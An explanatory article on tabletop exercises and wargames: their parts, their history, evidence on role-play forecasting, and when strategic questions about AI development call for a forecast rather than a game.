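# Tabletop exercises and wargames for strategic change driven by AI

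## What tabletop exercises and wargames are

A tabletop exercise is a discussion, usually lasting a few hours, in which people take assigned roles and talk through how they would respond to an imagined event. A wargame is an exercise in which people's decisions change how a simulated conflict or competition unfolds. Armed forces have used wargames for about two hundred years to train officers and test plans. Emergency services, ministries and companies now use both methods. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also used them to study artificial intelligence (AI), including how rival states would behave as the technology grew more powerful.

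No single definition of a wargame is generally accepted. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), the working definition is a scenario-based model of warfare in which the players' decisions affect events and events affect their decisions. NATO's definition is broader and covers any kind of competition. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* lists three essentials: people make the decisions; something resists them, such as an opponent, a shortage of money or missing information; and they learn the consequences and have to respond. For example, a player who sends ships through a strait finds out whether they got through, and fights on with whatever is left.

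A tabletop exercise is simpler. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes templates for them, and its *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2021) describes an informal, low-stress discussion of a scripted scenario, which starts from the organisation's existing plans and procedures. Nobody moves any equipment. The facilitator reads out an update, such as a power failure at a second site, and players explain what they would do in their own jobs. The facilitator presses them on who else needs to know, then reads the next update. The organisers write the updates beforehand, and in the simplest form of the exercise the players' decisions don't change them.

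In practice, tabletop exercises and wargames overlap. NATO Allied Command Transformation counts a seminar game, a guided discussion with no formal ruling on results, as a wargame if it has the three essentials. The *HSEEP Manual* (2020), the US government's doctrine for emergency exercises, allows for games whose consequences the organisers scripted in advance. Whether a player's choice can change what happens next is therefore a more useful guide than what the event is called.

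### The parts of a game

The scenario is the situation in which play starts, together with the events the organisers plan to follow it. Each player has a role. In a tabletop exercise this is usually the player's own job, while in a wargame it may be a foreign minister, a rival company or the enemy. Military organisers name the sides by colour, commonly blue for their own and red for the opponent. Play proceeds in rounds called turns, each of which stands for a fixed span of simulated time, anywhere from minutes to years. During play the organisers can introduce an inject, which is a new piece of information or an event, such as a leaked memo, a market crash or a call from an ally. They most want to observe decision points, which are moments when an actor must make a choice that closes off other options.

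A facilitator leads the session and keeps it on schedule. In a small exercise, the facilitator may also rule on what happens. A larger game has a control team, or white cell, which runs the game and rules on outcomes without playing a side. Adjudication means deciding the results of players' actions, and the UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes four ways to do it. In free adjudication, umpires use their professional judgement. In rigid adjudication, they apply rules and tables that they settled beforehand. Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the tables but lets an umpire overrule them. In consensual adjudication, players and umpires agree on the result. Tables are only as good as the data behind them, and the ministry warns that in free adjudication the umpire can become the dominant player.

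After play, the participants discuss the exercise in what CISA calls a hot wash. Under CISA's *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020), players and facilitators hold it immediately and ask whether the exercise met its objectives, what went well and which gaps need attention. The organisers then write an after-action report describing what happened and what they conclude from it.

### What sets a game apart from its neighbours

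People often confuse wargames with computer simulations. The *Wargaming Handbook* of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, distinguishes them by building up from a model, which is a simplified representation of an object or process. A simulation is a model run over time. A simulation game adds at least two parties whose behaviour is human, in a setting where their decisions do no physical harm. A wargame is a simulation game with a conflict between those parties. Software that fights battles without human players is therefore a simulation, though the same software can work out results inside a wargame. The Bundeswehr recommends simulation for technical matters, such as the effect of a weapon on a target, and wargames for matters that are hard to measure, such as the political fallout of a military decision.

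A wargame can also be very quick to set up. At ten in the morning on 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, the US Joint Staff approached Mark Herman, who had designed a commercial board game about the Gulf. By three that afternoon, Herman had a modified version in play. Planners used the game several times before the ground war began, with real figures for the forces. In the game, the war took two turns and the American side had almost no losses, a result that put Herman at odds with the Army's own analysts. The UK Ministry of Defence cites the story in favour of manual games. No large simulation could have been ready that afternoon, but one correct prediction is weak evidence for ranking the two methods.

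Game theory has little in common with wargaming besides the word "game". It is the mathematical analysis of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others choose, and the analyst has to specify the players, their options and how much they value each outcome. In a wargame, nobody has written those values down, and the players may well discover during play that they want something different from what they first thought.

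Written scenarios are more closely related to wargames. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) traces scenario analysis to the 1960s and to Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The method became famous through the oil company Shell, which had planned for several plausible futures and came through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its rivals. But the writer of a scenario chooses every side's moves, while in a game someone else plays the other side and tries to win.

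### From a one-hour problem to a six-week game

Exercises differ enormously in length, and the length governs how much detail they can hold.

| Format | Time | Detail | How results come about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision game | One or two hours | One situation on a page or two, with one or two choices to make | Players defend their choices in discussion |
| Tabletop exercise | About half a day; the templates from CISA allow four hours of play | A scripted scenario in several stages, with the organisation's real plans at hand | Mostly discussion; the script supplies the next stage |
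| Multi-day wargame | Two days to several weeks | Several sides, each with its own aims, resources and information | A control team adjudicates each turn |

The problem sets that nineteenth-century German officers worked through in training are an ancestor of the decision game. Andrew Reddie, a public-policy scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, describes them in the podcast interview *Wargaming's Past, Present, and Future with Andrew Reddie* (McBrien, Reddie and Patja, 2024). A decision game takes little enough preparation to repeat every week. A tabletop exercise takes more, and CISA tells planners to start at least three months ahead for a four-hour exercise.

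In a long game, players live with their early choices, and some conclusions emerge late. Rubel (2014), in *Wargaming for Innovation*, recalls a six-week game that informed the US Navy's 2007 maritime strategy. Its central insight emerged only at the end: every nation, including North Korea and Iran, had a stake in the working of the international system of commerce and security. Few ministers or chief executives could spare six weeks for a game, and the UK Ministry of Defence advises that most wargames be cheap, frequent and small.

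One format, the matrix game, allows adversarial play in a short session without a long rulebook. A player announces an action and gives several specific reasons why it should succeed. Other players may offer counter-arguments, and a ruling follows a brief discussion. Suppose the player for a government declares that inspectors will visit every large data centre in the country within a month. Her reasons are that electricity records show where the buildings are, that the owners want government contracts, and that an inspectorate already exists. The player for an AI company answers that the inspectors would not understand what they saw. The control team might rule that the visits take place but find nothing useful. Everyone would then have to plan the next turn around a government that believes it has checked the data centres.

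Accounts differ on who decides an action's outcome. The UK Ministry of Defence describes an experienced facilitator who leads the players through the argument and suggests adjustments, while NATO Allied Command Transformation has the players agree on how likely the action is to succeed, sometimes with a simple probability check to settle it. Both versions suit politics and new technology, where there are no tables for looking up results. The method also depends heavily on who takes part, because a fluent player with a weak case can beat a hesitant player with a strong one unless the facilitator knows the subject.

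### The US Navy's games against Japan

The most famous wargames took place at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, in the 1920s and 1930s. The college taught mainly through games, according to a history from the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University. Each year ended with a month-long "Big Game", which usually covered all or part of the plan for a war between the United States (Blue) and Japan (Orange). The college corrected the rules using results from the Navy's exercises at sea in the same years, such as the measured accuracy of air attacks.

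The United States needed a way to defend the Philippines, then a US possession an ocean away from its main fleet. An early plan, the "through ticket to the Philippines", was to send the battle fleet straight across to relieve the islands and defeat the Japanese navy in one major battle. In the games, Orange (Japan) usually responded by gradually wearing down Blue (the United States). The encyclopedia article *War Plan Orange* describes a 1933 game called Operations IV in which the relief force lost. The force had outrun its supplies and had nowhere to repair its ships, so damage that a fleet near home could have repaired put the American battle line out of action and gave Japan command of the sea. Planners turned to a slower advance that would take Japanese strongpoints in the Marshall Islands first.

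According to Rubel, a former head of the college's wargaming department, the games showed that the direct relief risked disaster, but they did not predict what would happen in the war or prescribe the alternative. Officers with authority had to accept the result and act on it.

Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet during the war, supposedly went further. He is said to have claimed that so many people had played out the war with Japan in the college's game room, in so many ways, that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the kamikaze attacks, in which Japanese pilots deliberately crashed their aircraft into ships. The UK Ministry of Defence places the remark in a speech at the college in 1950; Reddie told McBrien and colleagues that it is apocryphal. Even if Nimitz did say it, the remark is more convincing as a claim about preparation than about prediction.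 Two decades of games, with different players trying different things, will contain something like almost any course a war could take, and nobody in 1935 could have known which to expect. The kamikaze exception is also revealing, because the games included many aircraft on both sides but nobody had put in pilots under orders to die.

The games may have mattered more for their effect on the players than for their findings. Another Hoover Institution account holds that the college influenced the war less through the Navy's leadership in Washington than through the generation of officers it trained, who later built the campaigns and arsenals of the 1940s. Japan's navy also held wargames. Rubel writes that before the Battle of Midway in 1942, a junior Japanese officer playing the American side placed a task force northeast of the island, and Admiral Yamamoto's staff ignored the move because they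 did not believe Nimitz would have such foresight or be so bold.

### How the practice spread

Both navies got the method from Prussia. In 1811 a civil servant, Leopold von Reisswitz, built a table with a three-dimensional landscape and pieces in regimental colours. He and his son developed rules for it, and in 1824 they showed the *Kriegsspiel* ("wargame") to the chief of the Prussian general staff, who called it training for war rather than a game and recommended it to the whole army. Prussia's later victories led other militaries to copy it. An American officer, William McCarty Little, brought it to the US Naval War College, and German officers taught it to the Japanese, whose naval leaders credited it with part of their success against Russia in 1904–05, according to CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*.

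Civilians gradually joined wargames. From 1927 the German defence ministry ran games on security questions with diplomats, industrialists and journalists, because one explanation for Germany's defeat in 1918 was that it had planned only for the military side of war. During the Cold War, RAND and the economist Thomas Schelling used the method to study national strategy. Companies later adopted it too. At the end of the Cold War, the American arms maker FMC gamed a merger that its head favoured. The players replayed the game several times with changed assumptions and kept concluding that a different partner would be better. Games about AI are more recent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues trace the start of Intelligence Rising to 2018; in this game, teams play states and companies racing towards advanced AI.

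### Four purposes

People run games to train, to explore a problem, to test a plan or to persuade an audience. A training game works if its players make better decisions afterwards, which does not always happen. *Why Wargaming Works* (Perla and McGrady, 2011) compares the interwar naval games with one that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency played in July 2004. The 2004 game did not seem to help the agency when Hurricane Katrina struck the following year.

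Exploration looks for something that the organisers do not yet know. In 1942 the Royal Navy set up a unit to work out how German submarines were sinking so many ships in Atlantic convoys. Players in the role of escort commanders saw the table only through a restrictive screen, and the submarines' tracks were hidden from them. Early games suggested that the submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships and attacking from there, which proved correct. (The unit also trained escort officers, so a game can do two jobs.)

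A wargame can test an existing plan. Major General J. M. Grierson spent five months of 1905 gaming a German attack on France, with a British army on its way to help. The Admiralty expected 42 ships to carry the troops across the Channel in seven days. In the game, only 22 ships were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days, by which time Germany had won.

Persuasion is the purpose that sponsors are least likely to admit to, though it can be honest. In March 1998 the White House held a game on biological terrorism, around the time that President Clinton read a novel on the subject. A special cabinet meeting followed in April, and Clinton then asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. Perla and McGrady give the novel most of the credit. Games of this sort become a problem when people treat them as evidence. Reddie described to McBrien and colleagues games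 that designers built to give senior officials the experience of a crisis, but that others later cited as evidence of how a war with China would go. Rubel says that a game designed to validate an idea the leadership likes will validate it, whatever the idea's merits.

In 1966, Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College advised designers to choose one main purpose for a game and treat any others as a bonus. Games about AI do not always do this. The stated aims of Intelligence Rising, for example, are to explore plausible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. A session can raise awareness by alarming the participants without helping them explore plausible futures.

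## Deciding whether to forecast or to play a game

Preparing a game takes weeks or months, and playing it takes time from busy people. A sponsor should therefore first ask whether a forecast would answer the question with less time and effort. A forecast gives a probability for an event, or a range for a quantity, by a certain date. A good forecast requires a trend that will continue, a base rate from comparable cases, or a model that has proved reliable. Forecasters often have none of these for the largest effects of AI.

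### What a forecast needs

A trend is a series of measurements that the forecaster extends into the future. The forecaster needs confidence that the causes will keep working as before, but doesn't need a theory of why the series moves. A base rate is the frequency of an event among comparable cases. If 3 out of 60 dams of one design failed within twenty years, an engineer can start from a 5% risk that the sixty-first will fail within twenty years. A model is a set of rules linking causes to effects that lets the forecaster calculate results for conditions nobody has observed. Astronomers use models to predict the dates of eclipses centuries ahead.

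Neither trends nor base rates would have predicted the progress in mathematics in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, during a wave of results from AI systems. The previous record for a full year was four, so even a forecaster who expected the record pace to continue would have predicted about two in six months.

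The base rate for the most famous problems was just as misleading, because it came from a period when people did all the work. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize problems, and over the next 25 years mathematicians solved one, or about 4% a year. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

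AI scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, were a more useful trend and had been climbing steeply. But a forecaster can use those scores to predict the solution of open problems only by knowing how the two are related. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who takes part in a forecasting panel, put the chance that a Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2027 at 7%. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) explains that he had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original insights.

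Most analysts cannot supply everything a model of conflict requires. In *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*, Hanley (2017) draws on the mathematician Bernard Koopman to set out the requirements for computer simulations of military campaigns. The analyst must describe the system's state fully enough to determine its later states, at least statistically, so that a fixed proportion of many identical starts ends up in each later state. The analyst also needs the transition probabilities, which are the chances that a system in state *x* at time *t* will be in state *x′* at time *t′*. Simulations usually add the Markov assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how the system reached it. In such a model of competing AI companies, a company would ignore a promise its rival broke last year when responding to the rival's next promise, unless the analyst had included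 the broken promise in the state.

Hanley also warns against modelling the equipment and leaving out the people. Research by Barry Watts on pilots shot down in Korea and Vietnam found that 80–90% did not see their attackers until it was too late to react. A simulation of how well their radars and missiles worked would have missed the main cause of their losses.

People face deep uncertainty when they cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or the model that links causes to effects. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks, come close to this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey that asked a panel of AI experts when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of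 happening before 2100. If it did happen, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These forecasts are coherent, but a government could hardly write one plan that suits both 2039 and 2065.

### How forecasts of AI progress have scored

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were superforecasters, people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on those questions. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. The largest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters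 had given 2.3%.

The participants sometimes expected too much of new technology. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million tonnes a year by 2024 and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, assuming no change and extending the current trend were both more accurate than the individual participants. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did not beat extending the trend. Extrapolation is therefore a respectable method, and a sponsor who wants to replace it with a game should have a particular reason to expect the trend to break.

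Todd's October 2026 assessment, the most recent, covers 18 months of progress. Nearly everyone had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the general public made the largest errors, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies tended to overestimate progress, usually slightly. Todd had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, a faster pace than most of the panel expected. AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

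Some forecasts went out of date almost as soon as people made them. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, up from a starting figure of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research group METR credited a new model with 3 hours and 6 minutes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, on a hard set of programming problems, AI systems reached the median expert's figure for the end of 2030 soon after that survey closed.

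Some forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics were decades too late. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for AI solving a problem of Millennium standard was about 2054. Experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would help to solve one by 2040. The forecasting website Metaculus opened the question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) in October 2024. The median answer was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered, and the question counted only a proof that an AI produced independently and a journal published. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi (2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that forecasters still expected the proof in 2035 a week before it happened.

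One wrong assumption can make many forecasts wrong at once, so these misses don't necessarily show that every AI forecast should be moved earlier by some fixed factor. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts often landed halfway between the old pace and the new one. The new pace held, which is a large part of why those forecasts were too slow. If other forecasters made the same assumption, the 18 months are much weaker evidence than the number of missed questions suggests. Alexander reports that some experts doubt there is any special problem with forecasting AI. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

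No forecaster has a useful track record over longer horizons. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was barely correlated with their views on the risks of the coming century. If one expert gives a minister a 1% estimate of an AI disaster and another gives 20%, the minister cannot use their recent accuracy to choose between them.

Ordinary forecasts have become very cheap. Alexander writes that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on standard questions, which used to take a hired team weeks and thousands of dollars. They are weaker on conditional questions, which ask what will follow if something else happens first. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these, and the experts Alexander spoke to still rate them below top human forecasters. Most strategic questions are conditional.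 For example, a government wants to know how companies will react if it restricts a model, and what the restriction would cause, not just which events tend to occur together.

The institute is studying causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. Researchers can't rerun real events this way, and if they rerun a wargame, the players remember what happened the first time.

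### Why tipping points defeat extrapolation

A tipping point is a point past which a small further change causes a large shift that is hard to reverse. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described one way tipping points can arise in a 1978 model of collective behaviour. Each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must join a riot before that person does. The same reasoning applies to companies.

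Suppose that five AI labs are deciding whether to cut back on safety testing to release their models sooner. The first will cut back regardless of what the others do, so its threshold is 0. The second will cut back once one other lab has, the third once two have, the fourth once three have, and the fifth once four have. The first lab's decision leads the second to cut back, those two lead the third to do so, and so on until all five have cut back.

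If the second lab's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first lab still cuts, but every other lab is waiting for at least two cuts, so the process stops after one.

Let *r* be the number of labs that have cut so far, and *F*(*r*) the number whose threshold is *r* or lower. The next count is *F*(*r*), and change stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. With thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the count rises from 0 to 5, one lab at a time. With thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4, the count stops at 1 because *F*(1) = 1, even though the average threshold has risen only from 2 to 2.2.

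After the first lab cuts its testing, an observer has seen the same history in both cases, so no trend line can distinguish the industry that is about to abandon testing from the one that isn't. A survey of the labs would help only if it measured the second lab's threshold to within a single step, and the lab's own managers may not know it. Even if the cuts stop at the first lab, they can start again. If the third lab cuts its testing for an unrelated reason, such as a budget crisis, the count reaches two and the second lab follows, then the fourth and fifth.

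A game cannot measure these thresholds reliably either, because the players are not the labs. But it can make the players respond to one another's decisions, which helps the sponsor notice how much depends on the second lab. It is then more useful to ask what would make that lab hold out than how many labs will cut.

### The case for playing

Thomas Schelling, the economist who used games to study Cold War strategy, made the best-known argument for them in a 1987 essay, which the blog Conversable Economist quotes at length. He grants that games motivate people, help them remember, and let them try out policies or mock their own government's without taking responsibility. He argues that careful analysis could in principle reach any insight these benefits produce. But other players can raise possibilities that a person's own analysis could not, because nobody, however rigorous or imaginative,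 can draw up "a list of the things that would never occur to him".

The argument is sound, but it shows only that an analyst needs other minds, which a critical colleague or a good seminar can also supply. A game adds an opponent who has a motive to find what the analyst overlooked, and the analyst must then deal with the consequences. All the players can still overlook the same thing, as the American naval players did when they failed to anticipate kamikaze attacks.

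Schelling was especially interested in how one side reads the other's words and actions, and a series of games at the US Naval War College showed how that reading can go wrong. In *Whispers from Wargames About the Gray Zone*, an article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, Rubel describes games about deterrence between the United States and another major power. The players on both sides were senior intelligence and policy people who knew one another, at least by reputation. Although the organisers told them that signalling mattered, the American side consistently misread the other side's signals about how much the dispute meant to it, and the crisis escalated when it might not have. Each team could have written an accurate memo about what it intended to convey, but the misunderstanding appeared only when somebody else had to interpret the message.

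Hanley distinguishes problems by how determinate they are. Some systems are determinate, like planets, or statistically determinate, like a large number of dice. Other problems have what Hanley calls structural indeterminacy, meaning that not all their elements and factors are known. A forecast has to assign probabilities to outcomes, but nobody can list the outcomes of such a problem. Rubel, who sets out Hanley's argument, concludes that games suit these problems but cannot verify a hypothesis or forecast in any rigorous sense. They can indicate what could happen and expose the incentives in a situation.

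Hanley calls both games and simulations "pseudoexperiments" because they run on a model instead of on reality. Both need other methods to check and extend their findings. In a game, players make the human decisions that a program would make in a simulation, but the designers still choose what the players can see, what they can do and which effects count.

This last choice can destroy what makes a game useful. Rubel writes that in many American games after the Cold War, the weaker side avoided the stronger side's conventional forces and turned to political operations and special forces. The games were supposed to be about conventional war, so umpires usually denied these moves their intended effect to keep play going. Years later, Russia's seizure of Crimea and China's artificial islands surprised the same security community. A control team for an AI game could make the same mistake if it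 expected a contest over computing power and dismissed a player's attempt to win over the other side's engineers.

### Green's experiments

Experiments by Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand and later Australia, suggest that games can forecast. Green took real conflicts, disguised most of them, and asked people to pick what the parties had decided from a short list of options. Some participants used only their judgement. Others acted out the conflict in assigned roles, and their group's decision counted as its forecast.

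*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes how groups role-played conflicts such as a dispute between nurses and hospital management. For that dispute, each group had five people, with two representing management, two representing the union and one acting as mediator. Twenty of the 22 groups were made up of students, and the other two of people with relevant experience, such as managers and union negotiators. Each participant read a single role description and then an account of the conflict. They put on name badges, introduced themselves in character and arranged their own meetings. If the two sides had not agreed within 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator. Sessions typically lasted 45 minutes to an hour, and 18 of the 22 groups reached the same agreement as the real nurses and managers.

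Green also emailed 558 game theorists, of whom 21 sent back forecasts. Across the six conflicts in this first study, 64% of the role-play forecasts were correct, against 37% for the game theorists and 28% for people using unaided judgement. Critics suggested that the choice of conflicts had put game theory at a disadvantage. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to predict, and dropped one of the original six because its parties did not interact. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for all eight conflicts.

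| Conflict | Chance | Students' unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-players (nearly all students) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players seek a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company bids for a smaller one | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
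| Steel managers disagree over new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Averaged across the conflicts, role-play forecasts were correct 62% of the time (105 forecasts), compared with 31% for 23 game theorists (101 forecasts). Students using unaided judgement also scored 31% in the published article, while *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) reports 32% from a slightly larger set of forecasts. Role-players were more accurate than game theorists in every conflict, which would happen by chance about once in 256 tries if the two methods were equally good.

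More experience did not help the game theorists. Those with under five years in the field were right 38% of the time, while those with five or more were right 29% of the time. Before seeing any results, 77 academics, students and practitioners guessed that game theorists would be right 50% of the time and role-players 40%.

Running several groups helped a great deal. The most common role-play decision was right in seven of Green's eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common choice was right in three. The role-play decision was wrong only for the artists' protest, where the government gave in to the artists' demands, which few people in any condition had predicted.

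Armstrong, a forecasting scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, reviewed the first study in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002). He argues that its design favoured the game theorists, who were volunteers with a professional interest in doing well, while many role-players were students who happened to be in class. When he left out the conflict without interaction, role-playing was 61% accurate and game theory was 28% accurate, which is no better than chance. Role-playing was still more accurate when he removed the other conflicts one at a time.

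In the omitted conflict, the board of a drug company decided what to do about one of its products without its customers present. The game theorists did better than the role-players, by 84% to 76%, so the advantage of role-playing seems to come from the interaction between the parties. A later experiment supports this. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) tested the common advice to imagine oneself in the other side's position. Across nine conflicts, naval postgraduates made 101 forecasts this way and second-year university students made 107. Imagining the roles did not improve accuracy, whereas groups who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

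Careful use of precedent can come close to this. In a procedure called *structured analogies*, experts list similar past cases, rate how similar each one is, and match its outcome to one of the options. An administrator then works out the forecast. In *Structured analogies in forecasting*, experts using this procedure were right 46% of the time, against 32% for experts without it. Those who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time. For a familiar type of dispute, a few experienced negotiators who can recall similar cases may therefore serve as well as a role-play.

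### How far the result carries

The evidence for role-playing is strong for its size, but it comes from only a few researchers. Four of the six conflicts in the first study, and much of the data on them, came from Armstrong's own earlier work. Armstrong also told Green, with the journal editor's permission, that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers. In 2005 Green knew of no comparable research by anyone else. The game theorists also did not have to build formal models, so the experiments tested their judgement more than game theory itself.

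Two anecdotes agree with the experiments. In 1999 the executives of Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played their competitors in a new market. They ignored the behaviour they saw because it was so unlike what they expected, and a manager later told Green that the exercise had foretold the future "to our cost". *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) recounts how senior American officers played through the bombing of North Vietnam and found that a limited campaign would fail. The president chose a limited campaign, which did fail. People remember such stories because the game turned out to be right, so the anecdotes add little to the experiments.

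AI raises a harder problem than Green's conflicts, which had known parties, a short list of options and a decision close at hand. For six of the eight, somebody drew up the list after the conflict ended. These conditions are nearly the opposite of structural indeterminacy. Green's results and Rubel's warning can therefore both be right, because role-playing can forecast a choice from a list, while open-ended games are for situations in which nobody can list the options.

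The role-players also could not have learned anything about technology. Students who act out a water dispute know roughly how a dam works, but players in a game about an AI system that does most of a company's research rely on the designers to tell them what the system can do. If the designers are wrong, the players will not correct the mistake, however sincerely and skilfully they play.

Errors also accumulate over a long game. If players have a 62% chance of matching the real decision at each turn, and the turns are independent, their chance of matching all of the first five decisions is about 9%. The true figure could be higher or lower because each decision affects the next, but the accuracy of a one-hour negotiation does not carry over to a game covering ten years.

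The results carry over best to near-term disputes about AI that resemble the ones Green studied. For example, ten groups could spend an afternoon role-playing a negotiation between a regulator and a company over access to a new model, with four possible settlements. Their results may point to a danger as well as to the most likely settlement. Before a forecasting institute and a publisher negotiated over journal royalties, the chance of a cancelled contract was estimated at 12% using unaided judgement and 42% using role-playing. Both methods favoured an agreement, but the contract was cancelled. Armstrong argues that a 42% risk would still have justified precautions.

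### A procedure for choosing

1. Write down the decision that the answer will affect, and the date by which someone must make it. If every plausible answer leads to the same choice, neither a forecast nor a game is necessary.

2. Separate questions about what the technology will be able to do from questions about how people will respond. Games cannot answer the technical questions.

3. For each question, look for a trend, a base rate or a model. Ask what would have to stay the same for it to hold, and try it on a past period whose outcome is known. If it passes, make a forecast, preferably by combining several people's estimates, and compare it with a plain extension of the trend.

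4. Change the least certain assumption by the smallest plausible amount. If the answer flips, as it does when the second lab's threshold rises from 1 to 2, treat the forecast as one possible path and look for what could tip it.

5. Where the uncertainty lies in how known parties will choose among known options, run the same short role-play with several separate groups and count the results. Green reckoned that ten forecasts of this kind take the equivalent of about 50 hours of an expert's time, 40 of them for writing up the situation. Ask experienced people for analogies as well.

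6. If nobody can list the options with confidence, or the parties' aims may change along the way, play an open-ended game and use it to find possibilities, not to estimate their probabilities.

7. When a decision depends on both technology and behaviour, forecast the technology first, build the game's scenario from that forecast, and then turn what the players discover into new questions for forecasters.

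A government agency considering compulsory safety tests for AI could start with a forecast and then use it to set the dates of its games. It first needs to know when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. In the spring 2026 survey, the median forecast was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. Given the recent record, the agency would be wise to prepare for an earlier date too, and might set one game in 2027 and another in 2030.

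A game suits the question of how five competing labs would treat their testing once the first of them gets there. Imagine that the second lab holds out for two turns, then gives in because its largest investor threatens to leave, a pressure that nobody at the agency had considered. The agency cannot learn from one run how common that outcome would be, and it would need further runs with different players even to see whether it recurs. But it can now ask forecasters how likely it is that, within the next year, a major investor will tie its money to a release date. It can call the investor while it waits for their answer, then compare that answer with the break-even probability, the level above which preparing costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

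## Designing the exercise

Sponsors often arrive with a subject instead of a question. The agency that was considering compulsory safety tests might ask for a game about AI labs cutting corners. A dozen people could spend a day on that without helping the agency decide whether to require the tests. The designer should first find out what the sponsor would do differently depending on how the game goes.

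### The question

*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) calls an objective gameable if a game can realistically meet it. Whether an objective is gameable can depend on the audience as much as on the game. A game meant to win support for a new military doctrine might work on officers who respect games and are undecided, but not on officers already committed to another doctrine.

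Elizabeth Bartels, who has studied the design of policy games at RAND, sorts them into four types based on whether the sponsor wants to explore a system, compare conditions, find new options or evaluate performance.

An exercise that explores a system suits a problem whose parts nobody has mapped. An agency running one would need players who know different parts of the AI industry, such as an investor, someone from a cloud provider and a lab's head of safety. The rules would have to be loose enough for players to bring in an actor the designers had left out. Somebody must also record the players' reasons, because a list of moves doesn't show how they think the industry works.

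The agency might use games to compare conditions, for example to find out whether labs test for longer when they can see one another's test results. It would need at least two games that differ only in whether labs can see those results, with similar players and a facilitator who treats both groups alike. *Wargaming AGI Development*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes military games of this kind, in which one group fights with current equipment and another with new equipment.

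To find new options, the designer needs a problem that existing policies don't solve and players who are free to propose options that aren't on a list. If the only players are an agency's lawyers, they will probably rediscover the powers the agency already has.

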